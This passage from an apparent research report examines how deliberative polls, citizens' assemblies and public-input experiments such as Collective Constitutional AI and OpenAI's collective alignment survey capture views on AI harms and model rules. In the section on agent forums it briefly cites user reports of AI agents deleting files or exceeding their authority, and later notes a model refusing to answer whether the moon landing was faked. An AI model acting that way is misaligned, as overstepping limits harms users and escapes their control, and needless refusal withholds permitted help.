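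Surveying a random sample of the public is the best check on a ranking, because campaigners can't choose who is in it. It costs far more than collecting posts and tends to miss rare harms. A company could instead survey a random sample of the people who use a particular model. Only OpenAI could have done this for GPT-4o, so the public would still have had to trust the company's choice of questions.

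Analysts can also require a harm to appear in communities that have little in common. Suppose they accept a harm only if people mention it in at least 50 of the 1,000 subreddits. A campaign confined to three forums would fail, and to pass, a group would have to post in dozens of places with different moderators and regular members. More than half the posts about grief over AI companions come from three subreddits, so the requirement would show whether the rest are widely spread or come from a few similar forums.

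The same requirement can hide a harm that falls on one minority. Complaints about pay algorithms come mostly from forums for delivery drivers and people who label data, because few other people have their pay set this way. The drivers' complaints could be accurate and still not meet the requirement. Group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree with a statement, could also miss the harm if the other groups don't recognise it.

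Analysts can limit this damage by using how widely a harm is reported only to rank it, not to decide whether to include it. A harm reported by a single group would then stay on the list if someone could verify it, for example by comparing a driver's pay records with what the app had promised. The entry would state which communities the reports came from, so that readers don't mistake them for the view of the whole public.

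## How deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies work on AI

A survey of a random sample stops campaigners from choosing who answers, but many of those who answer have never thought about the subject. Someone who has never used a chatbot can still answer a question about how long it should store conversations. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies give people information and time to discuss it before asking what they think. A deliberative poll ends with a second survey, which produces percentages, while a citizens' assembly ends with a vote on recommendations its members wrote.

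According to *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, deliberative polling tries to show what the whole public would think under good conditions. If participants change their minds over a weekend, their final answers may no longer match the views of people who stayed at home.

### The steps of a deliberative poll

In October 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, held a deliberative poll with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on how AI chatbots should behave towards users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the procedure:

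1. **First survey.** The polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and asked whether they would join an online discussion.
2. **Control group.** Of the 5,476 who were interested, the organisers invited 3,974 and put the other 1,502 in a control group, whose members would answer both surveys without deliberating.
3. **Briefing.** Participants received background material on 38 proposals, with arguments for and against. An advisory committee had vetted it.
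4. **Small groups.** Participants discussed the proposals by video. Stanford's software managed the speaking queue, prompted people who had said nothing and stepped in when someone was uncivil.
5. **Questions to experts.** Each group agreed on questions, which experts with competing views answered in front of everyone. Group discussions and expert sessions alternated over the weekend.
6. **Second survey.** Participants and the control group answered the questions again.

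1,545 people took part, and 1,108 members of the control group completed the second survey. The participants were not strictly a random sample, because YouGov recruits from panels that people choose to join. It then weights the answers by traits such as age, gender and education. About a third of those surveyed were interested, and 39% of those invited turned up. At these rates, inviting everyone who was interested would have brought in only about 13% of the people first surveyed.

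The US participants appear to have been much more likely than US adults in general to have used a chatbot, so the participants may not be as representative of the four countries as Chang and colleagues say. Before the discussion, 59.5% of the US participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Pew Research Center put the share of US adults who had ever used ChatGPT at 18% in July 2023 and 23% in February 2024. The forum's question also covered other chatbots, but that is unlikely to explain the gap.

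Weighting by age and education evidently didn't remove the difference. This matters because people who hadn't used chatbots were generally more cautious. They were much less willing, for example, to let chatbots be offensive, so the forum's results probably overstate how much offensive output the public would tolerate. The error is limited because the views of users and non-users mostly moved in the same direction and ended up closer together.

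### What changed after the discussion

| Share who agreed, before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots may use past conversations without telling the user | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| They may do so if the user knows and can delete the history | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
| Chatbots should say they are bots in every reply | 28% → 27% | 20% → 12% | 22% → 6% | 34% → 19% |
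| Chatbots repeat biases in their training data | 48% → 51% | 56% → 60% | 53% → 64% | 57% → 69% |
| AI has a positive impact | 78% → 82% | 56% → 61% | 66% → 75% | 50% → 54% |

The first two rows separate a harm from the practice that can cause it. Most participants accepted a chatbot using their past conversations but objected to it doing so secretly. A forum post about a chatbot that remembered too much would rarely show whether its author objected to the use of past conversations or to the secrecy.

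Participants became both more aware of bias and more positive about AI. Some other worries became less common. In Brazil, for example, the share who thought chatbots would make students lose their ability to think critically fell from 60% to 53%. The surveys don't show which arguments or experts persuaded people.

Some of the change came from people who had started without an opinion. In the United States, support for using past conversations if the user knows and has a right to delete them rose by 10.7 points, while "don't know" fell by 8.1. Opposition to using conversations secretly rose by 16.1 points, but "don't know" fell by only 6.5, so some participants must have given up an earlier view.

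The control group helps to separate the effect of the discussion from that of news or of answering the same questions twice:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

If support had risen by 10.7 points among participants and by 3 in the control group, the estimated effect of deliberation would be 7.7 points. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without deliberation, which is uncertain here because only 39% of the people invited to deliberate attended, while 74% of the control group returned for the second survey. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more willing to change their minds than people who fill in another questionnaire.

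### Forums on AI agents and on Colorado's AI law

Meta held another forum in October 2024, with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, according to Meta's list of its forums. The forum was about AI agents, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) gives its two questions: how agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences, and how agents and users should interact.

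In November 2025, Meta and five other companies (Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft) joined Stanford in an Industry-Wide Forum on the same subject. It had 503 participants in India and the United States. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the main findings:

- Participants supported agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks but were cautious about complex medical and financial ones.
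- They were more open to independent agents if these protected privacy and asked for final approval.
- They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.
- They preferred agents that suit the user's culture, but wanted the agent to ask about it rather than guess from location or language.

Meta describes these views without percentages, so its summary doesn't show whether a finding reflects 55% of participants or 90%, or how much anyone's views changed. The findings still complement the Reddit posts about agents that deleted files or exceeded their authority. Most of the people who wrote those posts had already been harmed, but the forum suggests that people chosen without regard to such experience also want an agent to ask before it does something important.

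A month earlier, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had held a deliberative poll on the Colorado Consumer AI Act, a state law on software that makes predictions and decisions about people. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal duties of companies that build or use such software.

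Complaints tend to miss harms from AI software when the people affected don't notice them. In a deliberative poll, the organisers can explain how the software works and ask what protection people should have, even if the participants haven't noticed any harm themselves. Their answers show which safeguards they want, but not how many people the software has wronged.

A small sample makes the results less precise. Even if the 52 people from Colorado were a random sample, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 points, compared with 7 for the national group. Changes in opinion are easier to measure than the share of people who hold an opinion at one time, because the same people answer twice, but a poll of 52 could still miss a moderate shift.

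### How a lot with quotas works

Citizens' assemblies tend to have tens or hundreds of members. A simple lottery for a group that small can easily produce too many graduates or too few young people, so organisers combine a lottery with quotas. According to *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025), organisers first send out thousands of invitations, then draw the members at random from the people who accept, with upper and lower limits for each demographic group.

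For example, an assembly of 100 people for the US state of Wisconsin might need 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters. It might also need 30 to 36 people with a college degree. Each member counts towards several quotas, so organisers use software to find groups that meet them all, then pick one group at random.

A Swiss assembly on AI in November 2025 shows how many people decline. It was organised by the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, with the University of Geneva. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) compares the people who remained at each stage:

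| | People | University-level education | On the political right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| Willing to attend for four days | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% |

Only 2.5% of the people invited were willing to attend. Volunteers were more educated and less right-leaning than people who answered the survey but did not volunteer. The organisers partly corrected this imbalance by giving volunteers from underrepresented groups a better chance in the draw.

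Quotas balance only the traits that organisers include. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested whether balancing demographic groups also balances opinions. They took 1,151 people from a UK survey as a pool and drew 250 panels of 40 by each of four methods. They then compared how worried about climate change the panel and the pool were:

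distance = ½ × the sum, over all levels of concern, of |share of panel − share of pool|

A distance of 0 means a perfect match. Multiplying it by 40 gives the number of seats that would have to go to someone with a different level of concern:

| Method | Average distance | Seats out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lottery | 0.094 | 3.8 |
| Quotas for seven demographic traits | 0.095 | 3.8 |
| The same, plus political party | 0.091 | 3.6 |
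| The same, plus climate concern | 0.035 | 1.4 |

The demographic quotas did nothing to balance opinions about climate change, and adding a quota for party barely helped, even though party was related to climate concern. An assembly on AI could match the country in age, sex and education but still be more hopeful or more worried about AI than the country is. The Swiss organisers could have guarded against this because their survey had asked all 734 people how they felt about AI (37% were positive and 31% negative), but the quotas they describe don't include the answer.

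Selected members also drop out. Across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, Assos and colleagues found higher dropout rates among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and people with the least education. These groups include many people whose housing or benefits may depend on automated decisions. Organisers can choose reserves in advance, and Assos and colleagues show that the reserves are more useful when organisers choose them by predicting who will drop out.

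### When AI runs the discussion

Using AI to run a discussion may discourage some people from joining it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 German adults descriptions of tasks such as summarising arguments, checking facts and dealing with disruption. Each person saw six tasks, three done by AI and three by people, and said how interested they would be in taking part. Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, or about 0.15 standard deviations.

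The drop was larger among people who considered AI risky. It was about 0.47 points for someone one standard deviation above average in perceived risk, and about 0.13 points for someone one standard deviation below. Organisers of a discussion about AI could therefore lose some of the people most worried about the subject. The Stanford lab describes the platform it used for the Industry-Wide Forum as AI-assisted.

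The penalty is modest, and the survey measured interest in an imagined event rather than attendance. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch mention other research that found people who had tried AI facilitation preferred it to human facilitation. The effect is probably small compared with the 61% of invited people who didn't attend Meta's 2023 forum. Organisers could still reduce it by letting people choose a group with a human moderator.

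### Four days in Lausanne

The Swiss assembly met over two weekends:

- On the first day, members agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI and questioned two members of parliament.
- On the second day, they heard from more experts, worked in groups to identify problems and voted on their preferences. This produced eight clusters of issues.
- On the third day, they reduced the eight to five and wrote objectives for each.
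- On the fourth day, they drafted proposals, debated them together and settled disagreements by vote. Staff edited the text on a large screen while members watched.

The members wrote 20 proposals. They named several harms: dependence on AI and loss of human contact, job loss, AI output that people can't tell from human work, unauthorised use of authors' work, misuse of personal data, and cybercrime. They also objected to AI systems making decisions in people's place.

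Their remedies included a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit AI services. They also asked for more money for sports clubs, theatre and other activities that bring people together. A model developer reading Reddit posts about chatbot addiction would probably not consider this remedy.

The proposals are not binding. The EPFL AI Center calls them a working basis for academic, institutional and political debate. Its co-director, Marcel Salathé, hopes to extend the process to all of Switzerland's language regions, according to the center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. That would make the recommendations more representative, but parliament could still ignore them.

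### An Irish jury and a Californian consultation

A citizens' jury is a smaller version of the same method. In Ireland, an organisation of patients' groups, scientists and industry convened 24 people to discuss AI in healthcare from September to December 2024. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that they made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation and regulation to make sure the health service uses AI ethically. They considered it fundamental that AI should always work alongside humans, so they were more concerned about people being removed from care than about a particular malfunction.

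California opened Engaged California, an online programme, to every resident in May 2026. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The governor's office says the recommendations will help guide policy, alongside existing laws such as the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

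The environment is missing from the Reddit taxonomy but ranks among the top themes in California. The ranking is weak evidence of what most Californians think because participants volunteered, so an environmental group or a technology company could have urged its supporters to join. Assemblies whose organisers choose addresses at random prevent this by not accepting volunteers.

### Whether participants can discover a harm

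Deliberative polls are poorly suited to finding new harms. They collect considered opinions on a restricted set of options defined in advance, according to Revel and Pénigaud (2025) in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. The 38 proposals in Meta's 2023 forum came under 12 headings, including romantic relationships with chatbots. No heading covered what should happen when a company withdraws a chatbot that people are attached to, so the second survey could not have measured how strongly participants felt about this.

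The questions that small groups put to the experts are more open. If ten groups independently asked what happens to an AI companion when its maker shuts it down, the organisers would learn of a concern they had left out. They could publish all the questions, including those the experts had no time to answer, and use them to write the next survey.

Assemblies can add harms more directly. The survey before the Swiss assembly asked about six problems: malicious use, deepfakes and disinformation, privacy, uncontrollable AI, job losses and biased decisions. The members added dependence on AI, which they made part of one of their five issues, and the protection of authors' work. This shows that an assembly can go beyond its organisers' questionnaire, but both harms were already on other lists, so it doesn't show that an assembly can find harms nobody knew about.

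The list can also get shorter. Half of the 734 survey respondents were very or extremely concerned about biased or unfair decisions by AI systems, but none of the published proposals mentions them. The members may have considered the problem less urgent, or expected the proposed audit body to deal with it. They also had to reduce eight clusters of issues to five, so they didn't necessarily dismiss the harms that the final proposals leave out.

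Small groups are unlikely to include someone who has experienced an uncommon harm. If a harm has affected 1% of the population, a random group of 40 has a 33% chance of including at least one victim. For a harm that has affected 0.1%, the chance is 4%. Meta's forum had 393 participants in the United States, which would raise these chances to 98% and 33%, but under its format victims could not add the harm to the survey. Organisers of an assembly can invite people who have been harmed to give evidence, but only if the organisers already know about the harm.

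Evidence also shapes what members propose. Salathé's introductory talk in Lausanne covered Swiss initiatives and AI models that anyone can download. Members later proposed lasting public funding for AI research, and named EPFL and Apertus, a language model that EPFL helped to develop, as possible recipients. EPFL ran the assembly and would benefit from this recommendation.

This doesn't prove that the organisers steered the result. Before the assembly, 57% of survey respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, and 10% trusted technology companies. In the exit survey, members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. But people new to a subject can't easily notice which witnesses or facts are missing, so a high rating is only moderate evidence of balance. An organiser with no stake in research funding could have chosen the speakers.

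### Deliberation sponsored by companies

Meta's forums raise the same problem with more money at stake. Other AI companies also use these methods. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines the purpose, design and outcomes of projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some companies have gone further and used public input to train a model.

The first argument against company sponsorship is that the sponsor chooses the questions. Meta lists "agenda setting" as the first step of its process. It also chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users. The guiding questions for the 2025 forum were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. These are reasonable questions for a company that is building agents, but they presuppose that people will use agents. If a sponsor cited the answers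 as proof that the public wants AI agents, it would be presenting its own assumption as the public's view, which would be capture even if every participant had answered freely.

The 2023 questions were also mostly about how a chatbot should treat its user. In the 499 incidents that Li and colleagues studied, generative AI mostly harmed someone other than the user, such as the subject of a deepfake. A forum on how chatbots should engage with users can leave out most of those people even if its briefing is unbiased.

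The organisers reply that companies would otherwise decide these matters with even less public input. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, which houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab, argues that competition and profit could lead companies to overlook what ordinary people see as ethical problems. Before the 2025 forum, the lab promised in *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* to publish the findings.

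According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the organisers also had outsiders vet the 2025 briefings for balance and accuracy. These reviewers included the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Collective Intelligence Project and academics from two Indian institutions. Some of them also answered participants' questions.

The 2023 results suggest that such checks have some value. Opposition to secretly using past conversations rose in all four countries. Support for personalising chatbots with a user's online activity stayed at about a third in Germany and fell slightly in the United States, from 47% to 43%. Meta makes most of its money from advertising aimed at individual users, so a briefing designed to please it would presumably have made people more comfortable with the use of personal data. Participants did become more positive about AI in general, but so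 did members of the Swiss assembly, which no company sponsored.

Vetting is less useful when the survey leaves out a question. A reviewer can correct an unfair argument about whether agents should ask for approval, but may have no authority to add a question about whether companies should sell agents for medical or financial decisions at all. A sponsor could address this by letting the outside advisers, or a random group of citizens, write part of the survey.

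Sponsors can also choose what to do with the answers. In its summary of the 2025 forum, Meta calls public consultation an important step but names no product decision that followed. Cohere's chief AI officer said the findings underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. A company can find confirmation in almost any result if it hasn't said in advance what would change its plans. If sponsors promised to respond publicly to each finding and explain why they rejected any, the forum would be harder to use as publicity.

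Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for a global citizens' assembly that is independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. Independence from governments matters because companies can lobby the officials who set an assembly's question. Most other proposals would still depend on a government. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that makes a standing assembly on AI and society a key recommendation to the UK government. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended an assembly on the country's response to AI, according to *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement from Fine Gael, one of the governing parties.

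Unlike a four-day meeting, a standing assembly would have time to choose its own subjects and call its own witnesses. Someone would still have to pay for it and appoint the staff who write the first briefing.

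## Experiments in which the public helps write a model's rules

A citizens' assembly can recommend a rule for AI systems, but only a developer can train a model to follow it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both run experiments that linked public input more closely to training. In Anthropic's experiment, members of the public wrote and voted on principles that researchers then used to train a model. In OpenAI's, people ranked a model's answers, and staff used the rankings to look for changes to the company's rule book.

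### How a constitution trains a model

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model learns from written principles in four steps:

1. The model answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticises each reply in light of a principle and rewrites it. Researchers train the model on the rewritten replies.
2. The model writes two replies to each of a new batch of prompts. A language model reads both, along with a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and picks one.
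3. Researchers train a second model on these choices, so that it can score any reply.
4. The first model writes more replies, the second one scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

The constitution's principles affect the finished model only through many thousands of comparisons made during training, so the choice of prompts matters too. A principle about disability will probably have little effect if it applies to hardly any of the prompts.

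Anthropic still trains Claude in a broadly similar way. According to its *Election safeguards update*, the company rewards the model for replies that reflect a set of values and traits, then adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation on Claude.ai.

### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes what was, to the team's knowledge, the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. The experiment dates from 2023 and its models are long out of date, but the paper documents the organisers' decisions in unusual detail.

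A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Unlike in a deliberative poll, they did not discuss the statements with one another.

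Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, but the totals work out to 38 per person and 34 per statement. Moderators then cut the statements to 275.

### Group-aware consensus

The researchers ranked the 275 statements by group-aware consensus instead of simple majority, so that a large group could not outvote a small one on every principle.

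Polis finds the groups by placing participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and using a clustering program to divide the map. In this case there were two groups, with published sizes of 708 and 386. These add up to 1,094, so they apparently include some people outside the official sample of 1,002.

The score for a statement s multiplies the groups' levels of agreement:

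GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

Each P is the estimated probability that a random member of that group votes "agree". Suppose two thirds of participants are in group A and one third in group B, and 90% of A and 40% of B agree with a statement:

overall agreement = (2/3 × 0.90) + (1/3 × 0.40) = 0.73

group-aware consensus = 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36

The statement has a 73% majority, but its score is far below the 0.723 that a statement needed to enter the constitution. With two groups, a statement could reach that level with 85% agreement in both. The formula doesn't account for group size, so a group of 30 people can keep a statement out as easily as a group of 700. A "pass" also lowers the score because it doesn't count as agreement.

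The score falls as groups are added. If 90% of every group agrees with a statement, the results are:

| Number of groups | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.59 |

With a fixed cut-off of 0.723, this statement would pass with three groups and fail with four, even though nobody had changed their mind. An organiser can lower the cut-off to compensate, but the number of groups can also change how the statements rank. In the next example, four equally large circles of people, W to Z, vote on two statements. The two-group score combines W with X and Y with Z.

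| | W | X | Y | Z | Score with two groups | Score with four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Statement 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 0.65 | 0.30 |

With two groups, statement 2 comes out slightly ahead, because Y's enthusiasm hides Z's objections. With four groups it falls well behind. The score protects a minority only if the clustering makes it a separate group, so choosing the number of groups means deciding whose objections count. People with a disability or a particular job may be spread across both groups on the map.

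Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's own constitution. They matched that number because a constitution of familiar length was less likely to cause trouble in training. The cut-off score of 0.723 resulted from this count, not from a judgment about how much agreement was enough. Scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96 with a median of 0.70, so many statements scored close to the cut-off.

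Chance must have decided many of the close cases. Even if all the votes had gone to the 275 surviving statements, each would have received about 139, roughly 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. A statement with 85% support in both groups would then have a margin of error of about 0.11. Another sample of 1,002 people could easily have produced a somewhat different constitution.

### What the organisers decided

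According to the paper's appendix, people could take part only if they had read news about generative AI in the last four months and discussed it with friends or family in the last month. Trial runs without this filter had produced more spam. The researchers assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT is a much easier test to pass than reading about AI and discussing it, so the filter probably excluded far more than the other 42%. It excluded many of the people who are also missing from forums about AI.

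The organisers wrote 21 seed statements to show participants what a usable principle looked like, and based seven of them on ideas in Anthropic's constitution. Some were deliberately contentious, such as one that would have the AI protect free speech even when content is harmful or offensive. Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, since there were 275 statements in the end.

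At least eight of the 21 seed statements reached the final constitution, alone or merged with similar statements. They include being as helpful as possible and not endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty. The public approved these principles but did not write them. The seeds don't seem to have had an unfair advantage in the voting, because a little under half of all statements passed the cut-off.

Moderators removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, unintelligible or irrelevant statements. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a constitution alone could not give the model a way to do it. This standard is reasonable if the aim is to train a model, but it also excludes demands on the company. Someone who mainly worried that a developer might sell their conversations or withdraw their AI companion could not get a remedy into the constitution.

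Three people then merged statements that made the same point. Ten statements about objectivity became four, and six about avoiding harm became three. The researchers didn't want an idea to count more just because several people had submitted it without seeing one another's versions. The drawback is that an idea many people had independently carried no more weight in training than one only a single person had. Anthropic's own constitution has no such limit on repetition and uses the word "harmless" six times.

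### What the trained model did

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one with the public's principles and one with Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version emphasised objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. Some of its principles were less predictable, such as one against jealousy towards humans.

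| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows show Elo scores based on people's comparisons of the models' replies. The 22-point gap in harmlessness means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution in about 53 of 100 comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the difference only just significant and treat the two models as equivalent.

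The clearest difference was in social bias. The test uses questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, and measures whether the model relies on a stereotype to answer them. The model with the public constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

This result doesn't show that public authorship reduces bias, because the experiment compared only one public constitution with one company constitution, and Anthropic's staff could have written a principle about disability themselves. To separate the effect of who wrote a constitution from the effect of its wording, researchers would have to train models on several constitutions of each kind. The public did notice something missing from Anthropic's document. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a principle on respect for disability rights that came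 from this research.

Compared with the other model, the model with the public constitution gave answers two to three percentage points less similar to those of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in keeping with the public's emphasis on impartiality. But it answered questions of fact more readily. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

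Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution. Researchers have since begun to test whether models follow their developers' own rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time on average and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. A model trained today on a public constitution might therefore break it in a noticeable share of test cases, even if everyone agreed on its wording.

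The experiment also left conflicts between principles unresolved. The public wanted the model to be as helpful as possible and also the least dangerous, but nobody asked participants which should prevail when a user wants dangerous information. People agree more easily on such general statements. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may accept the same principle but disagree about how to apply it.

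### OpenAI's survey of August 2025

OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by asking about specific answers. Its public rule book, the Model Spec, describes how its models should behave and which instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that earlier pilot studies with around 1,000 people had informed some changes by February 2025.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the August exercise, for which the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. They did not read the Model Spec. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. They also rated criteria for a good answer and could write their own criteria.

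OpenAI then had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. If it refers to pairs of answers, a random ranking would agree with people half the time. The figure also depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the rules. OpenAI concedes that this model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced its rankings. It might have agreed with participants nearly as often without seeing the Model Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the model rank the answers again without rules or with another company's rules.

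Participants could also rank only the answers they were shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. If the answers are all alike, a ranking can't show that someone wanted something different. OpenAI reduced this problem by having three of the four answers represent different opinions. Those opinions still came from a model, although participants could add missing ones in their written criteria.

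### From rankings to rules

OpenAI turned the responses into proposed rules in two ways. In one, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. However, a researcher couldn't use the second method on hundreds of thousands of rankings, because there would be too many to read.

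The proposals then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers. Summaries of the exercise by two other companies, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), give these outcomes:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic, party or politician | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
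| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI had already intended this, but wanted more research and safeguards |

The adopted change was small. The old rule already allowed general persuasive political content that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them, and the new rule keeps that condition. The other two proposals would have let the models do considerably more, but they were not adopted, although many participants supported them.

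OpenAI decided what to do with the evidence the public supplied. It had made clear that changes to its highest-ranking rules were less likely to be adopted, and it did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI continued its work on public input after the survey. The 27 October version of its *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to human control over how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped, but this commitment does not imply that the public has a vote on the rules.

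In *CoVal* (January 2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, taken from the August exercise. One version of the dataset keeps all the usable criteria, including those that conflict. The other keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt that participants rated highly.

For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion called for no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another called for relevant Islamic context. The shorter version omits both and instead calls for a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

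They also tested whether the criteria predict what people prefer. In a new study with 982 people, participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria predicted the participants' combined ranking better, at about 75%, because individual differences partly cancel out. A rule that predicts the average preference fairly well can therefore be wrong for a large minority of the people it affects.

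Hitzig and colleagues say the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's. This lets other researchers study the disagreements but doesn't commit the company to anything.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose an edit to the rules, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Public feedback is one source of changes, along with internal testing, new products and changes in safety policy. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to public feedback since 2024. It has also released tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec.

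### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped to run the 2023 experiment, now asks people in many countries about AI every other month. It launched these Global Dialogues at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Participants answer questions and give their reasons through an AI-assisted website. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* counts seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Its review of the year, *Democracy and AI*, counts six rounds and over 10,000 participants, so the two totals must include different things.

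The index provides figures on some of the harms that forum users describe, which could not be obtained by counting Reddit posts. In it, 54% of participants find AI companions acceptable for lonely people, but 87.4% fear that children will become emotionally dependent on AI and 73.1% want to discourage children's attachment to it. About one in seven participants know someone who has had reality-distorting experiences with AI.

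The index's percentages don't describe the whole world, probably because its sample consists mostly of people who are online and already use AI. It reports that 67% of people use AI for emotional support at least monthly. That would be about four billion adults worldwide, far more than use chatbots for any purpose.

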